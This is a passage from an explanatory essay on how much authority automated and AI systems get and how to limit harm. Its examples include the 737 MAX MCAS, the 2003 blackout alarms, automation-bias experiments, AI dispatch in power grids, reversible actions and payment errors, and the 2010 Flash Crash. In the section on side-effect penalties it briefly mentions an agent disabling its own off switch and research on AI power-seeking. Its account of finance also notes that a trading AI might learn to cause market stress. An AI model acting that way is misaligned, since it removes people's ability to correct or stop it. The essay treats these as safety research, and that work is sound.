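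The levels describe who decides, not how much damage a decision can do. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm gripped and broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger at a tournament in Moscow. The boy had started his move before the robot finished its own, and adults needed several seconds to free him. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the boy had broken the safety rules by not waiting.

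A chess program that shows its moves on a screen chooses them just as independently, but it cannot hurt anyone. The danger came from the arm, which could grip hard enough to break a bone, although lifting a chess piece takes very little force. A weaker gripper would have protected the boy even if nobody had foreseen that a child might reach across too soon.

### Four limits on an action

Grip strength is a limit on magnitude, or how much a single action can change. Designers can also limit an action's rate, its duration and how often the system repeats it. For example, they might let a program open a valve by 1 percentage point a second for up to ten seconds, which caps each action at 10 points. Without a limit on repetition, though, ten permitted actions would open the valve completely. In general,

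total change ≤ number of actions × largest change per action

so a limit per action only limits the total if something also limits the number of actions, or reverses each one before the next.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing carried the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) over from a military tanker to the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

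In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees per activation, and only at high speed and under a high g-force. During development Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's full nose-down range. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a false reading from one sensor could now set MCAS off. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time.

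Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments after these changes, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. It assumed pilots would react to a false activation within 4 seconds, which was one reason it put the failure in the less severe "major" category. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in just over 9.

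Repetition made this much worse. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the stabiliser switches on the control column, but using them also reset the software. If the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds later, MCAS could move the stabiliser another 2.5 degrees from its new position. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would end each cycle 1 degree further nose-down. After four cycles it would have moved 4 degrees, although no single activation had exceeded its limit.

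Something similar happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. A sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, mostly successfully, and then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too small, the nose-down movements accumulated, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. MCAS also activated on a false reading before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that congressional investigators blamed Boeing's engineering, its deception and errors in government oversight rather than any single failure.

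Keeping the original 0.6-degree limit would have given the pilots more time, but it would not have limited the total stabiliser movement. Boeing's redesigned software does limit it. The software compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. That last condition limits the state the aircraft can end up in, however many times the software acts.

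### A system that takes over the whole aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has far more authority when it acts than MCAS does. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system at any time.

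The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the ground. An instructor in another aircraft radioed him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not act on advice, and the software pulled the aircraft up.

The software acts briefly, rarely and as late as possible, partly because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering. The direction of its mistakes may matter even more. A false alarm high above the ground usually makes the aircraft climb, whereas a false MCAS activation pushed an airliner towards the ground. An unnecessary climb could still endanger another aircraft in close formation, and a count of pilots saved does not include any such harm. But the record is good evidence that a system with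 a lot of authority can be safe if it uses it for one short manoeuvre that is nearly always harmless.

### The alarms that failed before the 2003 blackout

If software can only inform or advise, a person also has to make a mistake before anything goes wrong. This protection is weaker than it seems, because people rely on the software to tell them when to act.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout began in Ohio, in the area of a utility called FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what happened in its control room:

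1. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. It showed operators no further alarms and gave no sign that it had stopped.
2. At 14:41 the main server running the program failed. A backup server took over the program, still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later.
3. The failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. They thought they had fixed everything and did not check with the operators, but the alarms were still frozen.
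4. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than 93 per cent of its rated load.
5. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working.
6. Just before 16:06 another major line disconnected, and the failure began to spread beyond FirstEnergy's control.

The operators therefore had about an hour between the loss of the first of these lines and the start of the wider cascade. They could still control the grid, and most of their measurements were accurate. But nobody can watch every measurement at once, so they relied on alarms and assumed nothing had changed when no alarm went off.

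At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The alarm program's failure thus left the operator without information and also led them to distrust a correct warning from a person.

The same servers ran a program that adjusted the output of power stations to match demand. It stopped for two periods of about 14 minutes that afternoon, and the Task Force found no apparent harm from this. Its failure apparently did less harm than that of the program with no control, which helped to cause one of the largest blackouts in North American history.

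The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, argues in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes were the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not events such as "the alarm processor failed". FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees, and its computer staff could have called the control room. That is a fair judgement of responsibility, but it also matters to designers that a simple addition would have helped. As the Task Force points out, an alarm system can include an alarm for its own failure, and FirstEnergy's did not.

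### Experiments on automation bias

FirstEnergy's operators missed problems because the software gave no warning. People can also follow plainly wrong advice, and some of the clearest experiments on this tested doctors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each of those cases.

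The experiment compared sound advice with partly wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI. The doctors had taken a course on using AI, but it was not enough to protect them from the wrong advice.

Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in 80 per cent of cases, and very experienced ones in 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent.

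No patient's health depended on the answers in either experiment, and people may take more care when it does. Grid operators also work in teams and can consult other instruments. But the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and no emergency to deal with, so they were probably in a better position than an operator would be during a blackout.

### When advice becomes control

Restricting a system to advice is a safeguard only if the person receiving the advice can and will reject it when it is wrong. Time pressure can make that impossible. If software takes one minute to recommend a way to reroute power and an engineer would need an hour to check it, an operator with five minutes has to accept the recommendation unchecked or do without it. Patriot missile crews had even less time in 2003, when they shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified.

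A high volume of alarms has a similar effect, because one warning is easy to miss among hundreds. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation by Kroposki from a US national laboratory, gives the example that operators can face 1,000 alarms an hour, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each. At around 15:00 on the day of the 2003 blackout, software at the organisation that oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's region listed several hundred possible violations of grid limits.

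People may also have time to overrule a program but expect to be punished for it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from managers. A clerk who follows a program can blame it for the decision instead of having to defend overruling it.

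People may reject few recommendations because they have stopped checking or because the advice is good. To tell which, an organisation would need to know how often the advice is wrong. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and people reject only 1 per cent of all recommendations, at least four out of five wrong ones get through. Managers could measure the share that gets through directly by mixing in recommendations they know to be wrong, as the medical researchers did, provided that they stop anyone from carrying them out.

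### AI in grid control rooms

Conventional software, such as FirstEnergy's, has controlled power stations for decades, but grid operators have been slower to give AI that authority. In 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations that treated it as an aid to operators, not a substitute. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) listed only two machine-learning tools in use at ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the electricity load in Texas. One predicted the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detected unusual market prices. Real-time recommendations to operators were still a future possibility.

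By 2026 AI had a larger role, though still mostly an advisory one. California's grid operator uses AI agents to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with the operator. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly 3.4 minutes each. The agents analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, and staff make the final decisions.

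This saves staff time only to the extent that they do not redo the analysis, so they must rely on it to some degree. But they mostly review plans for the next day, which leaves hours to notice a mistake. The same reliance would be more dangerous in an emergency.

At an industry panel that Khuhro describes, someone asked how to test for events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. The comparison is good advice. The second line of defence is less convincing, because a person can easily review a recommendation but may never learn of an event that the software missed. FirstEnergy's operators were in this position before the 2003 blackout, when their alarm software failed without their knowing.

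*国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), describes an AI model that filters the 20,000 to 30,000 alarms reaching Shenzhen's distribution control room each day. A dispatcher now watches fewer than 50 signals a day, down from an average of 750. This probably makes important alarms much easier to notice, so the filter may well reduce the overall risk. But if it wrongly removed an alarm, the dispatcher would get no warning, as in Ohio. Staff could guard against this by regularly checking a sample of the removed alarms.

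The same model checks the written instructions for switching equipment in under 20 seconds, a task that used to take a dispatcher about 30 minutes. This makes the process safer if the dispatcher still does a separate check, but if the model's check replaces the dispatcher's, the software gains authority even though it still doesn't control any switches.

Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, has a stricter rule on paper. In *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, 李 (2026) reports for the *Hebei Daily* that the city's power dispatch agent has been on trial since February 2026 and that every instruction needs a safety check, a person's confirmation and a log entry. When several lines fail at once, the agent can propose a plan within a minute, whereas a dispatcher told the newspaper that traditional methods might take hours. Confirmation is then a weak safeguard unless the dispatcher can test the plan faster, such as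 with an independent simulation.

At least one Chinese pilot project has gone beyond advice. On 12 June 2026, strong sunshine in Xinchang County produced more solar power than local customers could use, and electricity began flowing backwards through the network. An AI agent immediately ordered hydroelectric units to stop and changed how five local lines operated, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The lines ran at 10 and 35 kilovolts, far below the voltages that carry power between regions. Starting with such lines limits how much the agent can affect directly, although the effects of a mistake repeated across many counties could accumulate.

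Such direct control still seems unusual. A source in an article by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, says AI in China's grids mostly assists with decisions. People in the industry expect "AI assists, people decide" to remain the rule for a long time, according to *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), a report in China's *Economic Information Daily* (经济参考报).

In North America, custom seems to limit AI's authority more than specific rules do. A February 2026 post on Energy Central, an industry website, notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards mostly predate generative AI and do not address it. They do affect where the software can run. According to Kroposki's slides, the standards do not currently allow cloud services in control rooms, although Khuhro reports that another national laboratory pointed to ways of building cloud applications that comply. The standards would not stop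 a utility from giving an AI program on its own computers control of a switch.

Kroposki describes a prototype that suggests steps one at a time, such as changing the output of power stations, for an operator to approve or reject. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. His list of future functions includes automation "especially in emergency condition". AI may perform worst in unusual conditions like these, though the Iberian blackout shows why automating the response is appealing.

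Researchers at South China University of Technology and their partners propose widening AI's authority in stages, starting with low-risk tasks and with people supervising throughout. 朱 (2026) reports in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* that their framework restricts an agent to a set of safe actions and checks that the grid could still survive the loss of any one component. The check is more valuable than the restriction if the software repeats it before every action. A list of safe actions has the same weakness as the limit on MCAS, since many small permitted steps can add up to a dangerous change. A check on the resulting state of the grid would stop the sequence before it became dangerous, provided that the measurements it uses are correct.

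## Whether a harmful action can be undone

Checking an action in advance matters less if people can easily undo it afterwards. That depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how much money or effort that would take, and whether someone will notice the error in time.

Suppose a company's payment software sends £10,000 to the wrong account at 9 a.m., and the bank holds outgoing payments until 5 p.m. A clerk who spots the mistake at 10 a.m. can cancel the payment in a few minutes, for perhaps £5 in wages. If nobody notices until the next morning, when the recipient has withdrawn the money and vanished, the company loses the £10,000. The bank's delay only helps if the company checks its payments before 5 p.m.

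The cost of undoing an action matters because people can repair almost anything if they spend enough. *Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software), therefore counts an action as irreversible if nobody can compensate for it or if the cost of doing so is prohibitive.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

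1. Someone has a complete record of it.
2. Whoever wants to restore it can do so without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Even then, undoing an action can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, added a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the program's edit. This erased the colleague's work every time. A procedure that compared the versions could remove the program's edit and keep the colleague's, but if both edits were on the same line, it had to leave the decision to a person. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more subsequent work there is to preserve when undoing it.

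### Reversibility in formal models

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR* that research on automated planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it. The same idea applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. In each state, an agent chooses an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A step is reversible if the agent can return to the earlier state.

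Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this into a number. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the largest achievable average of γ^*N*

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs two steps, *R* is 0.81. If it can never get there, *R* is 0. When γ is exactly 1, *R* is simply the best chance of ever getting there.

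Krakovna and colleagues wanted to discourage an agent from causing irreversible side effects that its designers had not thought to forbid. One option is to penalise it whenever it can no longer return to a baseline state, such as the one it started in. But that penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases costs the agent no more than breaking one. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over every state *s*:

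penalty = average of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

Suppose the agent could reach ten states from the baseline. One action leaves nine of them within reach and another leaves four, and neither allows a return to the baseline. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives penalties of 0.1 and 0.6, whereas the simpler method gives 1 for both.

Tests of this idea used gridworlds, tiny simulated maps made of squares. In one, taking the shortest route to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. Agents with no penalty or with the simpler penalty took that route. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

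The choice of baseline caused stranger problems. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it could not be undone. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both problems.

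Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed that comparison as part of a related method, attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

adjusted reward = task reward − weight × (total change in ability / total ability after doing nothing)

"Ability" is the reward the agent could expect if it pursued a different goal from then on. Turner and colleagues chose these other goals at random, and as few as five were enough. Random goals work because breaking equipment or blocking a path makes nearly any goal harder to achieve. The penalty also counts gains in ability, since an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

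The full method passed all five gridworld tests, while relative reachability passed three and an agent with no penalty passed two. But the full method planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, and a version without such a model failed the off-switch test.

Both methods are hard to apply to a real domain. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. A network with 1,000 switches, each open or closed, has about 10³⁰¹ states. The basic formula also gives every state equal weight, so it cannot treat a death as worse than a misplaced box. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from people's judgements.

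Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline either. In their example, an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. A grid controller in an emergency has a similar problem, because many harmful actions look acceptable compared with a blackout.

Narrow systems may not need such a general penalty. Krakovna and colleagues accept that explicit rules can be enough for agents in a narrow set of environments. Engineers who know a payment system well can probably list most of the actions they could not undo.

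### What followed the gridworld experiments

Attainable utility preservation reappeared in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Some recent work on AI agents is closer to the engineers' list. In POLAR, a person records in advance what would undo each action, and the software blocks any action that can't be undone well enough. Kang and colleagues tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones did worse. At the shop, five of the six did worse. Because the scores measure task completion, they are better evidence of how much caution reduces performance than of how much harm it prevents.

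Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were more severe.

Such ratings may not reduce how often software has to ask before making harmless changes. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. Their rules caught all 29 of the recorded attacks they could analyse, while the simpler rule caught 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating web visits as possible leaks, and therefore as impossible to undo.

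Undo features are still rare in this field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

### The value of waiting

People may do better to postpone a decision they cannot undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about developing natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it using the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming.

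Suppose farming would earn £80 million in the first decade and £120 million in the second. The intact forest would be worth £20 million in the first decade and either £300 million or £40 million in the second, with equal probability. Nobody will know which until then.

- Clearing it now is worth 80 + 120 = £200 million.
- Preserving it for good is worth 20 + (300 + 40)/2 = £190 million on average.
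- Waiting a decade, then choosing the better use, is worth 20 + (300 + 120)/2 = £230 million on average.

Waiting is worth £30 million more than clearing the forest now, because the country can still clear the forest later if it turns out to be worth little, while clearing it now gives up that choice. A comparison of only the first two options leaves out waiting and so favours clearing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the result does not depend on a dislike of risk.

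The argument only works if waiting brings useful information. Waiting also costs money, in this case £60 million of lost income in the first decade. If farming had earned £120 million in that decade instead of £80 million, clearing the forest at once would have been the better choice. The OECD adds that damage can grow during a delay, as with climate change. It also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

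For a company adopting narrow AI, the argument supports keeping the old method available. A utility that tests new control software while keeping its dispatchers and their manual controls can go back to them if the software performs poorly. If it dismisses the dispatchers first, it may not be able to replace their experience. The argument is much less useful in an emergency, when the damage may spread before anyone learns anything from waiting.

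### Card payments, bank transfers and cryptocurrency

Payment systems differ in who can reverse a transfer and for how long:

| Payment | Who can reverse it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| By card | The cardholder's bank, through a chargeback | Often about four months |
| Settled transfer between banks | The recipient, by sending the money back, if necessary under a court order | Depends on the law and the contract |
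| Cryptocurrency | Usually only whoever controls the receiving account | None |

When a customer disputes a payment, a chargeback takes the money back from the shop and returns it to the customer. If the shop has already sent the goods, the chargeback moves the loss to the shop instead of removing it.

Large transfers between banks, by contrast, are normally final once they settle, so the sending bank cannot take them back. This irreversibility can help keep a failure local. Suppose bank A pays £100 million to bank B by mistake, and B uses it to pay bank C. If A could reclaim its money the next day, B might have to reclaim its own payment from C, and the error would spread along the chain. Because the transfer is final, A bears the loss unless B agrees to return the money or a court orders it to.

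Cryptocurrency networks usually have no operator who can reverse a transfer, and the recipient may be anonymous. One exception followed a theft in June 2016, when an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on that network. Under the fund's rules, the attacker could not spend the money for several weeks, and in that time most of the network's users agreed to adopt new software that returned it to investors. A minority refused and kept using the old version. Reversing the theft required both that delay and a level of agreement that few victims could expect.

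### Citigroup's two mistakes

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third noticed it 90 minutes after it went through, according to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). The bank reversed the credit within several hours. Citigroup said that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts and that it could not have made a payment of that size.

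A much smaller mistake had taken far longer to resolve. Citibank, part of Citigroup, handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The Second Circuit's *In re* (2022) describes the error of 11 August 2020, when Citibank meant to send the lenders only interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter a repayment of the whole loan and direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account. Unless staff overrode the default, the software would send the principal out of the bank. All three people who had to approve the payment missed the error.

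Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Park (2022), one of the appeals judges, explains in *In re* that the law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. But there is an exception for some creditors who receive money they were owed. In February 2021 a trial judge applied it and let the lenders keep the money.

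The appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, just over two years after the payment. It held that the exception did not apply, because the loan was not due for another three years and the lenders had reason to suspect a mistake. Revlon's finances were so poor that its debt was trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value.

The $81 trillion error was about 90,000 times larger than the Revlon payment, but it met all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. Citigroup had a record of the correct balance and the authority to restore it, and no money had reached anyone outside. In the Revlon case, Citibank also knew what it had sent, but it could not recover the money without the lenders' cooperation or a court. For payment software, whether a transfer leaves the bank may therefore matter more than its size. Designers could let a program move money freely between the bank's own accounts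 but delay transfers to anyone outside. They could also make the internal account the default destination.

Contracts can also make payments easier to reverse. After the 2021 ruling, lenders widely accepted clauses that require them to return mistaken payments. Thomson Reuters reports that by early 2025 these clauses appeared in 88 per cent of the deals in a survey by the company Noetica. The clause settles who owns the money, but it may not help if the recipient has spent it and gone bankrupt.

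### Lasting harm and careless users

Restoring a system does not always repair the harm. If software wrongly cuts off a district's electricity, an operator may be able to reconnect it within minutes. But a patient at home who depends on a ventilator with a four-hour battery can get through a two-hour power cut and may die in a five-hour one. A payment system can recover from an outage after a customer has already missed a rent payment, and nobody can reverse the deaths caused by a weapon.

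The formal models can represent this only if their designers include the patient in the state. In a model with only lines and switches, both power cuts would count as fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and they treat severity as a separate question. A regulator should therefore ask both whether engineers can restore the equipment and what happens to people before the repair is complete.

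Being able to undo errors easily may also encourage carelessness, much as Perrow feared that backups would encourage people to take risks. Suppose a payments team makes 10 errors a year and cannot reverse any of them. The company then introduces a delay that lets the team catch and cancel 90 per cent of its errors. If the team relaxes and makes 30 errors a year, only 3 get through. It would have to make 100 errors a year to cancel out the benefit, or 20 if the delay caught only half of them.

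Carelessness is therefore a weak argument against an undo, though a stronger one if the undo is unreliable. To detect carelessness, a company has to count the mistakes it reverses as well as those that cost it money. Citigroup does this for very large errors. According to Lake, an internal report listed 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Mistaken transfers that leave a bank are rarer but not unique to Citigroup. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) mentions five publicly reported since 2014, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

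## Automated systems that react to rivals: trading and weapons

Citibank had two years to contest its overpayment to Revlon's lenders in court. In a stock market or a war, rivals can respond to a mistake within seconds, often with software, and each response can provoke another. No single designer controls this coupling. Knight Capital's router was faulty, but two systems can also cause damage together when both work as intended.

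### Two programs that drive each other

Suppose two firms run trading programs, A and B, that sell when prices fall. Each sale lowers the price a little, so when one program sells, the other does too. B sells 0.8 contracts for every contract A sells, and A then sells 0.9 for every contract B sells. Each round of A's selling is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the size of the last, and the reaction dies out. If A's owner changes A to sell 1.5 contracts for every contract B sells, each round is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the size of the last, and the reaction grows.

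| Round | A sells, B sells (product 0.72) | A sells, B sells (product 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 80 | 100, 80 |
| 2 | 72, 58 | 120, 96 |
| 3 | 52, 41 | 144, 115 |
| 10 | 5, 4 | 516, 413 |

With a product of 0.72, total sales approach (100 + 80)/(1 − 0.72), or about 643 contracts. With a product of 1.2, they keep growing until a firm reaches a limit or someone intervenes. In that case, if a round takes a hundredth of a second, the amount A sells per round grows a hundredfold in about a quarter of a second.

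B's owner changed nothing between the two cases. A test of B alone would not reveal the danger, as with two networks that depend on each other. B's owner would also need to know A's number, which A's owner has good reason to keep secret and can change at any time. A grid operator can estimate how failures spread from years of outage records, but a trading firm's records may become useless as soon as a competitor updates its software.

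Other traders can stop the growth. If they buy 30 per cent of what each program sells before the other program reacts, the product falls from 1.2 to about 0.59 (1.2 × 0.7 × 0.7). The two programs are harmless again, but only while those buyers stay in the market.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

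Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, released their joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They described a feedback loop:

1. The fund company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them.
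3. Few other buyers remained, so these firms traded largely with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. The extra trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived.

The price of the E-mini fell by nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. Stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level, made the end of the fall steeper. They accounted for about 400 contracts in the last five milliseconds, when the price dropped by 6 points.

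At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) uses the exchange's records to show that prices started to recover almost immediately afterwards and were back to their earlier level by 2:55. Individual shares took longer to settle. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

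### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, did not accept the regulators' account. It replied that its markets had functioned properly and that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge, a trade that protects an investor against losses elsewhere. Both claims are compatible with the staff report, because a feedback loop can occur without a malfunction or a dishonest trader.

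In 2015 the US government added another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, or trying to move the price by placing large orders he did not intend to complete. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, but Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. His orders were at prices far from the current one, and the researchers found that such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They consider the staff's explanation consistent with the data, but acknowledge that nobody can now rule out that a program reacting to Sarao's orders set off the fall.

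Another paper titled *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) points to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Arbitrage traders buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is more expensive, which normally brings buyers from one market to another. When they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market. In the two-program example, this would be like removing the traders who bought 30 per cent of each round.

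These explanations all describe too few buyers for the speed of the selling, and they differ mainly on why the buyers were missing. The remaining uncertainty matters for containment, because if investigators with millisecond records still disagree about the cause years later, nobody could have diagnosed it in the four and a half minutes of the crash.

### How trading halts restore slack

A halt helps because it gives other buyers time to arrive and people time to switch a program off, which restores some of the slack that fast trading had removed. It doesn't change the programs themselves, so if A and B restart with the same rules and nobody else has joined the market, they will resume selling.

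The five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling these trades as late. The recovery began right after that, so traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The pause may also have given the data problem time to clear up, in which case both the pause and trustworthy data were necessary.

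Accenture's shares traded at one cent more than three minutes after the pause, which shows a limit of halting only one market. The E-mini was recovering while trading in some of the shares behind the index was still chaotic. Regulators responded to the crash with circuit breakers that pause trading when a price falls too fast. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that a handful were triggered on an average day, and more than 1,000 on a single day in August 2015. These pauses are better than one-cent prices, but they leave traders unable to value any fund that holds the paused shares.

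AI could worsen both the reaction and the shortage of buyers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using AI to trade might take increasingly similar positions and so amplify a shock by acting alike. It also considered the possibility that a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The warning was about future systems. A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues gives some reason to take the first concern seriously. In the simulation, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available orders to slower investors who trade on what a company is worth.

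### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that finds and classifies targets with radar and destroys them with missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

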